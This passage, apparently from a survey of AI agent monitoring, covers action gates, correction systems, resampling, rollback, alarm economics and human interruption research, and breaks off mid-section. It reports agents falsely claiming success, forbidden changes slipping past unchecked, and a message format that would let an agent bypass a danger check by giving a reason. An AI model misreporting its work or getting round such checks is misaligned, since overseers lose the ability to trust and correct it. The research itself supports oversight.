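Success rose with the airline gates but not here, probably because there were few runs to rescue. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the 1,390 unchecked runs, they found that forbidden changes had gone through in only 28.

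Explaining why an action was rejected doesn't help an agent that cannot act on the explanation. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in a loop where the model plans, proposes an action and then judges the proposal in a separate call. A rejected proposal goes back with a critique. After three rejections in one turn, the system lets the last proposal through. More than 95 percent of the 2,414 sequences of rejections ended after one rejection. In the 28 runs that reached three rejections, the critique was the same each time, and only one run succeeded. Allowing more attempts would therefore have changed almost nothing.

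The loop used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, but the success rate hardly changed. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's success rate rose from 22.7 to 23.3 percent when its judge had the policy rules. Most of the extra tokens probably went to planning and judging on every turn, even when nothing was rejected.

Ending the run instead uses fewer tokens, but the agent completes fewer tasks. In *ToolSafe* (2026), agents completed noticeably less legitimate work when they were stopped whenever the monitor detected planted instructions. Feedback that let the agent continue preserved the completion rate and sometimes improved it.

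### Corrections that are spaced and limited

An agent can also receive a message when nothing has been blocked. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can correct an agent many times in one run, within limits. It intervenes only after an attempt has failed. A separate model analyzes the record, identifies where the attempt went wrong and writes guidance, which the agent reads at the start of its next attempt.

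Agents follow such guidance less as they continue. Across 173 new attempts, the agent complied in 99 percent immediately after reading it, in 71 percent at the fifth tool call, and in fewer than half by the thirteenth.

AgentTether therefore repeats parts of the guidance during the attempt. After each tool call, it checks for identical repeated calls, actions that have drifted from the goal, unexpected destructive actions, and required steps the agent still hasn't taken. If it finds a problem, it adds a correction to the tool's result, so the agent reads both together. It can also intercept a reply that would end the task too early and send a message in the user's place, so that the agent takes another turn. It spaces corrections out, allows at most three reminders per run about unfinished steps, and stops once the agent has done everything the guidance required.

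The test used 261 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of them on the first attempt and then had up to three more tries at each of those.

| Later attempts | Tasks repaired | Agent turns per task | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 53 (43%) | 66.5 | 1.38 million | 16.3 |
| Guidance at the start | 74 (60%) | 59.3 | 1.15 million | 13.5 |
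| Guidance and corrections | 85 (69%) | 56.4 | 1.20 million | 15.6 |

The headline comparison, 69 percent against 43, is a fair test of the whole system because every method had the same number of tries. The effect of interrupting is the difference between the last two rows. Adding corrections repaired 16 tasks that guidance alone did not, but failed to repair five that guidance alone did. If corrections made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. Of the net gain of 11 tasks, ten were in banking, where runs are long and many actions change an account. With GPT-5.4 on banking tasks, corrections raised the number repaired from 52 to 56 of 86.

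But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues left out the 138 tasks that Qwen3.7-max finished at the first attempt. The experiment therefore can't give a disruption rate, and a developer who switched the corrections on for every run wouldn't know how they affect runs that would have succeeded without them. The system also needs to be told when an attempt has failed. The benchmark provides this information, but in ordinary use there may be nobody to provide it.

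In banking, the tasks that corrections rescued received an average of 11.3 corrections each, while the three tasks that corrections spoiled received an average of 29.3. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a correction keeps firing around a required action, the agent may replan instead of taking that action. This is plausible, but a task that never succeeds goes through all its attempts, so it would receive more corrections anyway.

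*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes Governor, a system that uses less compute because it needs no second model. It labels each step as exploring, executing, planning or verifying, and applies seven rules to the sequence. After 12 exploring steps in a row, it adds a message telling the agent to stop and try a completely different approach. After three executing steps without a check, it tells the agent to verify its work. Each message takes 50 to 100 tokens, and the agent can ignore it.

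In the four days before Governor went live, the agent succeeded in 88.1 percent of 101 runs. Afterwards it succeeded in 94.3 percent of 246 runs, and average token use fell from 275,000 to 154,000. This is not a fair comparison, as Deng partly concedes. The tasks were real work on a live system, so the second period may have brought easier ones. There were also few failures, 12 before and 14 after. A standard chi-square test on those counts, with the small-sample correction that Governor uses, gives about 3.1, below the 3.84 that Governor requires before it adjusts one of its own rules.

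The token saving is larger, but the records behind it need checking. Deng reports average run lengths of 22.2 steps before and 14.0 after, but 3,015 steps in 347 runs is an average of 8.7.

Runs in which a rule fired succeeded 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent for runs in which none did. That doesn't show that the messages worked, because a run that fails in its first few steps ends before any rule can apply. Half of the 14 later failures were in runs where Governor never intervened. Deng switched off one rule, meant to end long runs, after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4 percent of the time.

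### Drawing another action

Resampling puts nothing new into the agent's context, and each extra draw costs one more generation and one more check.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what this costs on average. Let ε be the chance that a proposal is wrong, and c the cost of a check as a multiple of the cost of a proposal. If the check never errs and the draws are independent, an accepted action takes 1/(1 − ε) draws on average, and its cost, counted in proposals, is

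(1 + c)/(1 − ε)

GPT-6 Astra got 4.9 percent of steps wrong on chains of 16 calculations, each using the result of the one before, and a check cost 0.874 times as much as a proposal. With these figures, the formula shows that checking every step multiplies the cost by 1.97. Redrawing accounts for very little of the increase, because a step needs only 1.05 draws on average. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains came out right.

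Real checks make mistakes. Suppose one passes 20 percent of wrong proposals and rejects 5 percent of right ones (both figures are invented). Of 1,000 proposals, 49 are wrong, and the check discards 39 of those, along with 48 of the 951 right ones. More than half of the discarded proposals were right, but the agent still needs only 1.10 draws per accepted action on average, and the share of accepted actions that are wrong falls from 4.9 to about 1.1 percent. Here a false alarm leads to one extra draw and check, which is a much smaller loss than a derailed run.

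All this depends on the second draw having a fresh chance of being right. Take an agent that errs on 10 percent of its proposals. If the risk is 10 percent in every situation, two draws in a row are both wrong 1 percent of the time. If instead the model is always wrong in one situation out of ten, both draws are wrong 10 percent of the time and redrawing achieves nothing. In general, with p as the chance of error in a given situation,

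chance that the second draw is wrong, given that the first was = (average of p²)/(average of p)

This gets closer to 1 the more the errors cluster in particular situations, as they seem to do. GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied so sharply between steps that Zhao, Guo and colleagues reject a single rate as a description of their data. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the numbers in mathematics problems and found that failures were concentrated on a few values and recurred when the model tried again.

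*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) separates tasks that an agent sometimes fails because chance choices lead it off course from tasks that it always fails because it keeps taking the same wrong path. Resampling suits the first kind, and the sooner the better, because one step off the usual path made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too.

A monitor's errors can also be systematic. If it flags the right action every time, resampling will keep discarding that action until the model proposes a worse one that passes or the system stops trying. Blocking the action and giving a reason at least lets the agent supply the missing confirmation.

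Resampling also needs a trigger. Many of GPT-4o mini's failures on airline tasks seemed due to chance, since it succeeded in 29.6 percent of attempts but succeeded in all five attempts on only 8 percent of tasks. Resampling might have avoided many of these failures, but without a gate there was no way to tell from the record which actions to resample.

Retrying is riskier when the first action may already have run. For example, a tool can send a customer a message and then time out before reporting success. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that retried after this kind of failure without checking often repeated actions that had worked. Checking the state of the outside system before each retry reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

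### Corrections that leave a way to finish

Corrections worked best when they gave a specific reason, left the agent an allowed action it could take, and stopped an error that would otherwise have been permanent. When the agent has no such action, even a well-explained block tends to end in failure.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) examined false alarms by running six assistants through 1,242 harmless conversations with a monitor called Policy-Guard. The monitor held back 175 legitimate calls until the assistant completed a step such as asking for confirmation, then let them pass. It blocked another 147 legitimate calls and never approved them. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 conversations, 100 of which failed. Overall, failures rose from 91 without the monitor to 174 with it, so the calls that stayed blocked could account for the whole increase.

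Sometimes the system can find an allowed action itself. Sankar and colleagues reviewed 1,613 refusals and judged that in 252 of them, changing the details of the call might have been enough to make it permissible. The others needed a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval, or no call at all. An automatic search found a permitted version for 88 of the 252, usually a refund to the original payment method, and typically took 2 milliseconds. The agents never saw these suggestions, but in 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the same call the search had found. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66.

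*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a blocked agent an alternative. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, as the company's travel manual requires, the refusal quotes the rule and describes the distance check to run first. With MENTOR, the share of airline tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 34 to 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55 to 64 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. On one set of tasks, Gemma 4 scored 51 percent unguarded, 28 percent with a language model judging its calls, and 72 percent with MENTOR.

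Part of that advantage has other causes. MENTOR also reminds the agent of unfinished duties after allowed calls, and normally prevents the agent from stopping while any remain. Its rules come from the same manual that defines success, so its advice includes much of the answer. The advice helps less when an agent follows instructions poorly. Llama 3.1 sometimes gained little from the messages and did better when the system changed the probabilities of its next words directly.

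An agent needs a way to decline a correction that may be wrong. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system for data-science agents, uses messages that instruct the agent to act on each issue in its next step or state in one line why the issue does not apply yet. That wording suits failure alarms, but with a danger alarm it would let the agent bypass the check by giving a reason.

A correct and specific block can still be unnecessary. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools themselves reject most forbidden changes and return an error that the agent can read and act on. When Reddy and colleagues added gates there, the success rate on eight tasks fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

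## What does it cost to undo work or start again?

Warning an agent or blocking an action doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has overwritten a file it needs, it may be unable to recreate the file. The system can then restore an earlier state or start the task again, but either may discard good work along with the bad.

### How a rollback works

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a rollback system for coding agents. It works as follows.

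1. As the agent works, the system keeps saving the files in its folder, along with the text the model has read so far. Each pair of files and text is a checkpoint.
2. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks a checkpoint and writes a note about what it learned from the failed attempt.
3. The system brings back deleted files, reverses edits and removes files created since the checkpoint. It also cuts the model's context back to what it contained then, and adds the note.
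4. The agent continues from there. The system takes the earlier replies and tool results from its log, because running those steps again would repeat their effects.

The note must leave out anything that the rollback has made untrue. If the agent picked up a key before the rollback, it can remember where the key was, but it no longer has the key. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* therefore carries over facts about the environment, earlier milestones and the reason for the failure, but no description of the agent's current situation.

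In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical images, catalogue a set of images, and leave six deliberately malformed test files untouched. It ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When the agent carried on, it made new malformed files that didn't match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements. Restarting restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. When the agent was rolled back to just before the cataloguing, it kept its repairs and met all ten.

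### What a restored folder leaves unchanged

Restoring an agent's folder can recover files that the agent overwrote there, but it doesn't undo work done elsewhere. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Suppose the agent also saves an itinerary in its folder, and then the flight reservation falls through. Restoring the folder removes the itinerary but not the hotel reservation, which is in the hotel's database. The agent has to cancel that reservation, perhaps for a fee. The email stays in the traveller's inbox whatever the agent does. If the system has also cut back the agent's context without leaving a note, the agent may not know that it sent the email and may send another.

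Checkpoints in coding products have the same limits. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Cursor's documentation, Google's *Checkpointing* for Gemini CLI, and Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* for VS Code.

| Product | When it saves | What it can restore | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Omits changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents, and linked files |
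| Cursor | Automatically | The agent's changes to the code | Omits the user's manual edits |
| Gemini CLI | Before a file-editing tool runs, once the user approves it | All project files and the conversation; it then proposes the same tool call again | Off by default |
| VS Code | Before each request | Affected workspace files and the conversation | Does not reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services |

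Consider the agent that repaired the tests and then deleted branches on the shared server. If the user gave Claude Code both jobs in one prompt, the nearest checkpoint is from before the repair. Restoring it would undo the repair and leave the branches deleted.

Replit, an online development platform, includes connected databases in its checkpoints. Few research systems can undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

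Where an action can't be undone, the system can delay it. Atomix lets the agent make reservations immediately and cancels them if the job fails, but it holds any email until the whole group of actions has succeeded, and the agent receives a message that the email is queued. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 500 jobs that failed before an email was due to be sent. Without protection, all 500 emails went out. Cancelling earlier actions after a failure let 400 through, and returning to a checkpoint and replaying the work let 200 through. Atomix let none through, and it delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of successful jobs. But when the researchers deliberately labelled the email as the wrong type of action, 300 went out.

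Holding emails did little for task success. In a customer-service test where tool calls failed 30 percent of the time, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 16 with checkpoint replay. Atomix adds very little computing time and needs about 17 lines of code per tool. The larger drawback is that an agent that needs a reply to its email can't get one until the system releases the email. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also holds irreversible actions until the whole job is checked, and reports modest increases in approvals and delay.

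*UndoBench* (2026), which measures recovery separately from ordinary task skill, found severe duplication of actions whose confirmations were lost. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* reports that checking the outside system before a retry doesn't always prevent duplication, because the check can return outdated information.

### Going back, starting over or carrying on

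Zhuang and colleagues compared these responses on 82 long engineering tasks. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first unmet requirement. A run ended in failure after five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Response | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
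| Roll back | 87.8 | 51.2 |
| Carry on, with a safety monitor blocking actions | 34.1 | 36.2 |

The safety monitor was a small model that judged every action before the agent could take it. Adding the monitor nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, even though the agent could keep working after each block. Part of the drop may have occurred because the system also blocked an action whenever the monitor crashed or gave an unreadable answer.

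The test conditions favoured rollback, because the agent was always correctly told that its work was incomplete and many tasks included operations that the ordinary tools couldn't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 finished 83.1 percent with rollback, 78.7 percent by carrying on, and 70.8 percent by restarting. Rollback and carrying on differed by only four tasks, which could be chance.

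Zhuang and colleagues made a more direct comparison using 50 failed runs. They copied the files and context at the end of each run, then let the agent try again both with and without rollback. The agent succeeded in 15 runs with rollback and four without.

An incomplete rollback can be worse than none. When the system restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4's success rate on the 82 tasks was 43.9 percent, compared with 62.2 percent when it carried on without a rollback. The restored context no longer matched the files. Restoring both but leaving out the note gave 51.2 percent, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes. Restoring the files and including the note, without restoring the context, gave 65.9 percent. Claude Code lets users restore the conversation and keep the current files, the combination that did worst here, though users can tell the agent what has changed.

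The note mattered in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* too. On simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9 percent of the time on its own, 69.4 percent with rollback alone, 70.5 percent with notes alone and 76.8 percent with both. The full method needed about ten extra model calls per task, seven of them to decide whether to go back, and it went back less than once per task on average. An older method, GA-Rollback, went back about three times per task and lowered DeepSeek-V3's success rate by 14 points, though it raised Qwen3.8-27B's by 2 points.

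How far an agent should go back after an interruption depends on how much it has already done. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 30B on 30 tasks that it normally completes, and made one model or tool call fail in each run. The failures were temporary, so the interruptions resembled false alarms in runs that were going well. The agent then restarted, resumed with an error notice, or went back to the start of the current turn (its work on the user's latest message).

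After early failures, 112 of 120 restarted runs succeeded, compared with 91 of 120 resumed runs. The success rate for restarted runs, 93 percent, was the same as for runs without a failure. Restarting also used 22 percent less energy per successful run than resuming, counting the energy spent on failed runs. After late failures, resuming used 24 percent less than restarting. Time per successful run followed the same pattern.

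Panigrahy and colleagues express the choice as an inequality. Restarting costs less per success when

(S + E)/p_restart < (E + D)/p_resume

S is the energy already spent, E is the energy a fresh attempt would use, and D is the extra energy resuming uses on top of finishing the remaining work. The two p's are each option's chance of success. S is small early in a run, so starting over is justified even if it is only modestly more likely to succeed. If the two chances are equal, restarting is worthwhile only when S is smaller than D.

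Going back one turn was a good compromise. After a late tool error, it succeeded in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 28 for restarting and 24 for resuming. It also used the least energy per success, although its lead over resuming could be due to chance. Across all the failures tested, it used on average 6.5 percent more energy than the best choice for each failure, while always resuming used 15.2 percent more and always restarting 18.7 percent more. The ranking was different for Mistral Small 3.2 and gpt-oss-20B, where resuming used the least energy of the options tested after late tool errors.

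### The last recoverable point

An alarm can also come too late for a response to work. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured when this happens for simulated robot arms, whose state a computer can save and restore exactly. Two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, turned camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Each attempt could last up to 220 small movements, called steps.

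The models made 1,562 attempts, of which 262 failed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored thousands of saved checkpoints and ran 128,340 alternative continuations from them, mostly with slight random disturbances to the arm's movements. They tried each response at least four times per checkpoint, and 16 times where the result was close. They counted a checkpoint as recoverable if the chance of success, cautiously estimated, was at least 50 percent. The last recoverable point is the latest checkpoint that qualified.

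In the main test, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 of 481 tasks. Only 14 of those failures had a checkpoint from which the model could have recovered by continuing. In the other 52, its chances were poor even at the start, so an earlier alarm would not have helped unless the system could respond in another way.

The other response was a short script that froze the arm, lowered and released the object if the gripper was closed, and pulled the arm back before the model took over again. With the script available as well as continuing, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable checkpoint. The script probably helps by moving the arm somewhere new, since a model that continues from a failed grasp may keep repeating it. Without the random disturbances, continuing rescued none of the 61 failures that could be tested, but the script still made 31 recoverable. For 13 failures that were recoverable both ways, the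 script moved the last recoverable point by a median of 40 steps, usually later.

The script did not help every model. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either response. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT weakened by heavy disturbances, the script lowered the number of recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41. Whether a run is recoverable therefore depends on both its state and the response.

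### When stopping and restarting pays

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when a monitor should stop an attempt and reset the robot. Without the monitor, a failing robot continues until the time limit, and then needs a reset anyway. A correct alarm therefore saves only the remaining time. A false alarm costs a reset and a new attempt. Stopping breaks even when the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm equals

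f* = [p/(1 − p)] × [d·c·(T_f − t_d)]/(Δ + C)

with Δ = 1 + c·(t_fa − T_s). All costs are in resets. The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT and a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 13.7% |
| d | Share of failures that set off an alarm | 87.9% |
| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Average length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
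| t_d | Average time of a correct alarm | Step 133 |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| T_s | Average length the falsely stopped attempts would have had | 116 steps |
| C | Expected cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor | 0.297 |

Δ is the reset, measured in steps, minus the steps saved by stopping the attempt. A false alarm adds Δ plus C, the work of doing the task again, for a total equivalent to 1.24 resets. A correct alarm saves 87 steps, or 0.09 resets, so about 14 correct alarms are needed to offset one false alarm. Successful attempts also outnumber failures by about six to one, so the monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0 percent. Its actual rate was 7.25 percent.

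An ideal detector, which flags every failure at step 0 (d = 1, t_d = 0), would break even at a false-alarm rate of 2.8 to 3.3 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4 percent for π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur. With more false alarms than that, even this detector would lose more than it saves.

None of the four types of real monitor did reliably better than never intervening in the two main tests. One seemed to do slightly worse, even with a false-alarm rate of only 2.3 percent. Across 15 pairings of monitor and test set, the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks of detection quality and timing, but none of the 15 comparisons with never intervening. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight configurations raised no alarms. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13 but did not produce a clear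 gain.

Monitoring did better where failures were common. With the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one type of monitor lowered costs in three of six tests, and the largest reduction came where 34 percent of attempts failed.

### From robots to software agents

The formula also applies to software agents, but the 2 to 3 percent limit depends heavily on how much effort a restart takes. The main calculation counts a reset as equivalent to ten typical successful attempts. That may suit a robot if somebody has to put the objects back in place, but a software agent working in a disposable copy of a project can often start again with almost no effort.

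The result for the monitor in the table reverses if resets take few enough steps and the other figures stay the same. The monitor would break even at about 76 steps per reset, roughly four-fifths of the length of a typical successful attempt. If resets took no steps, it would break even with false alarms on about 15 percent of successful runs, twice its actual rate.

When resetting takes no time or resources, a false alarm mainly wastes the work already done. In a 500-step coding run, that loss is small at step 10 but covers nearly the whole run by step 490. A software agent can often avoid most of it by returning to a recent checkpoint, which a physical robot usually can't do.

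The formula also assumes that a new attempt has an average chance of success, which is doubtful for the 52 failures that had poor odds from the start. A software agent that always makes the same mistake would also gain little from a restart, and a handoff would probably be more useful.

All 262 robot failures ended at the time limit, so a score that only counted how long each attempt had lasted separated failures from successes perfectly. This makes detection look easier than it is. When the progress monitor could use only the early part of each attempt, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Many software agents fail sooner, by submitting a wrong result, so stopping them saves less time. But the robot calculation assumes someone notices every failure and tries again. If an agent wrongly reports success, as the airline agents often did, there may be no second attempt without an alarm, which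 makes the alarm worth more than the time it saves.

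## Do agents lose their place when interrupted, as people do?

Rollbacks and restarts discard work deliberately, but an interruption can also cause unintended damage if the person or agent resumes at the wrong point or with the wrong plan. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades. Their findings suggest what to look for in agents, and they apply directly to the people who answer a monitor's alarms.

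### How people return to a task

When a phone rings during a task, a few seconds pass before the conversation starts, and a few more pass between the end of the conversation and the person's first action on the task. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) call the first delay the interruption lag and the second the resumption lag.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain why resuming takes time. A goal, in their sense, is an intention to do something, such as typing the next figure into a table. Many earlier theories treated goals like items on a stack, a structure from computer science that returns the latest item intact when a program needs it. Altmann and Trafton argue that people have no such store. Goals are ordinary memories that fade and compete, and the most active one directs what a person does next. In simplified form,

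activation = ln(n/√T)

where n is how often the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since the goal formed. Take T in seconds, and suppose somebody formed a goal 36 seconds ago and has used it six times. Its activation is ln(6/6), or 0. If the interrupting task gave them another goal four seconds ago, and they have used that one six times too, its activation is ln(6/2), or about 1.1. The newer goal wins. To get the old one back, the person needs a cue, something they linked to the goal before the interruption and see again afterwards, such as a half-filled table.

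The formula also implies that rehearsing a goal just before switching tasks should help, because it raises n. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 people who planned tank missions on a computer. Each person was interrupted 30 times over three sessions, each time to classify objects on a simulated radar screen for about 30 seconds. Eight people got an 8-second warning and nine got none. To remove helpful cues, the software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated every window before the planning task returned.

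People thought aloud during the experiment, so the researchers could count how often they prepared. The warned group prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, and the unwarned group for 3.1. The warned group also resumed faster in the first session, but this advantage had disappeared by the third because the unwarned group had improved with practice.

Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving simple puzzles, and found that they took longer to retrieve a goal when it had been suspended for longer or when the interruption was more complex.

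### Errors after a three-second interruption

A person can lose their place without hesitating. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the student judged whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether it was red or yellow. Every picture on the screen allowed all seven judgements, so students had to remember which one came next.

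About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type characters into it. Two hundred students typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, and the other hundred typed two, which took 2.8 seconds. The table shows how often students performed the wrong step after an interruption.

| Length of interruption | First step afterwards | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
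| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions caused about one extra error per 25 interruptions, and the shorter ones about one per 43. By the second step after an interruption, the error rate was back to normal. Students carried out the step they chose as accurately as usual, and after the shorter interruptions they were no slower. After the longer ones, they repeated the step they had just finished more often than they skipped a step.

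Altmann and colleagues designed the task so that nothing on the screen showed the student's place in it. Most work leaves more signs of where a person stopped, and people also adapt to frequent interruptions. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) simulated an office in a laboratory and had 48 people answer emails as a company's human resources manager. They answered 12 emails without interruptions, 12 while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with questions about human resources, and 12 while the questions were about other subjects, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

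| | No interruptions | Questions on the same subject | Questions on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People finished the emails about 10 percent faster when interrupted, not counting the time spent on the interruptions, and didn't make more errors. They were faster partly because they wrote less. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and become more stressed as a result. The inbox probably also helped, since it showed which emails still needed an answer. If people who review alarms respond the same way, a manager who tracks only their speed and errors will miss the added stress.

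### Waiting for a better moment

How much an interruption disrupts someone also depends on when it comes. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, measured pupil size to find when mental effort was lowest and highest during three computer tasks. In document editing, effort was lowest between the last edit and opening the save menu, and highest when the user had placed the cursor and was about to type.

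Twelve people then did these tasks with interruptions. They took 2.1 seconds to resume when interrupted at a low-effort point, 6.7 seconds at a high-effort point and 5.7 seconds at a random one. They also found interruptions at low-effort points less annoying, though with so few people that difference could be chance. Low-effort and high-effort points were only a few seconds apart on average, so a system doesn't have to delay a message for long.

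Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, describe software that automatically delays interruptions until a breakpoint, a boundary between one unit of activity and the next. For a programmer, a fine breakpoint might be switching from editing code to compiling it, a medium one moving to another source file, and a coarse one leaving the code to use a media player. The interrupting application specifies which type to wait for. In earlier controlled experiments, interruptions at coarser breakpoints were less disruptive. But Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, found that their models were better at detecting breakpoints than at distinguishing the types. Holding notifications until a breakpoint still reduced frustration and reaction time.

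A monitor could deliver many of its alarms this way. If an agent has already stopped to wait for approval, a few more seconds make little difference. But an alarm about an agent that is still working and may be causing harm should reach the reviewer at once.

### Why people stop answering alarms

Good timing doesn't help if people have learned to ignore the alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and sounded alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were genuine. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were genuine.

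Reviewers who match the share of alarms they investigate to a monitor's precision can miss many of the harmful actions it flags. The invented monitor from the first section flags eight of ten harmful actions and raises 20 false alarms, so its precision is 29 percent. A reviewer who investigates 29 percent of its alarms, and can't tell beforehand which are genuine, will catch about 2.3 of the ten harmful actions. A stricter monitor might flag only six harmful actions but raise just two false alarms, for a precision of 75 percent. A reviewer who investigates 75 percent of its alarms will catch 4.5, almost twice as many, even though this monitor has lower recall. Real reviewers can often see what an alarm is about before deciding whether to investigate, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

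*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies of people who worked with automated aids of varying reliability. On average, people performed worse with an aid that was less than about 70 percent reliable than with no aid. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, probably because they then depended more on the aid.

That 70 percent refers to reliability, which in this research usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including the times it correctly raises no alarm. It is not a minimum precision. The invented monitor is 98 percent reliable by that measure because it judges 978 of 1,000 actions correctly, even though most of its alarms are false. When harmful actions are rare, almost any monitor will be at least 70 percent reliable, so the figure is little help in estimating how many false alarms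 a reviewer will tolerate.

Hospitals show how large the problem can become. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors raised more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89 percent were false. Nurses can't investigate every alarm and still do the rest of their work, so they leave some unchecked. Users of coding agents develop a similar habit when a product keeps asking for their approval.

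### What a pause changes for an agent

An agent doesn't have to remember its place, because its context records the request, its earlier actions and their results. If the system saves that context on Friday and resumes the run on Monday, the model receives the same text as it would have after a one-second pause. The context doesn't fade with time, much like the stack of goals that Altmann and Trafton found implausible in people.

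But the agent's context may no longer match the world. If a colleague merges a branch over the weekend, nothing in the context shows it. In the rollback experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, an agent whose context didn't match its files did worse than one that carried on.

After an interruption, the warning also stays in the agent's context for the rest of the run, whereas a person can forget a phone call. The February study showed that one ill-timed message can make an agent abandon an answer it already has. But in the AgentTether experiments, agents followed guidance less and less as they continued, although they could presumably still read it. That looks a little like human forgetting, but it must have a different cause if the text is still there.

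Agents come closest to real forgetting when a run gets too long for the model's context, because many systems then summarise or remove the older parts. Warnings, explanations and extra steps fill the context sooner, but a pause alone doesn't. If the summary omits an action, the agent may repeat it, much as the students in the UNRAVEL experiment repeated steps. Nobody appears to have measured how often interruptions cause agents to repeat actions in this way.

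### Changing a web task partway through

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) presents InterruptBench, the most direct test of interrupted agents. The benchmark uses 165 web tasks on five simulated sites, including an online shop, a forum and a map. For each task, a language model rewrote the user's request so that it lacked a detail, contained a mistake or had an unnecessary condition, and wrote a message from the user correcting it.

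Each agent first worked through the faulty request without interruption. Zou and colleagues then replayed the first 60 percent of that run's actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. They judged both runs by what the user finally wanted. The table shows the results for requests with a missing detail. "Successes lost" are tasks that the agent finished without the message but failed with it.

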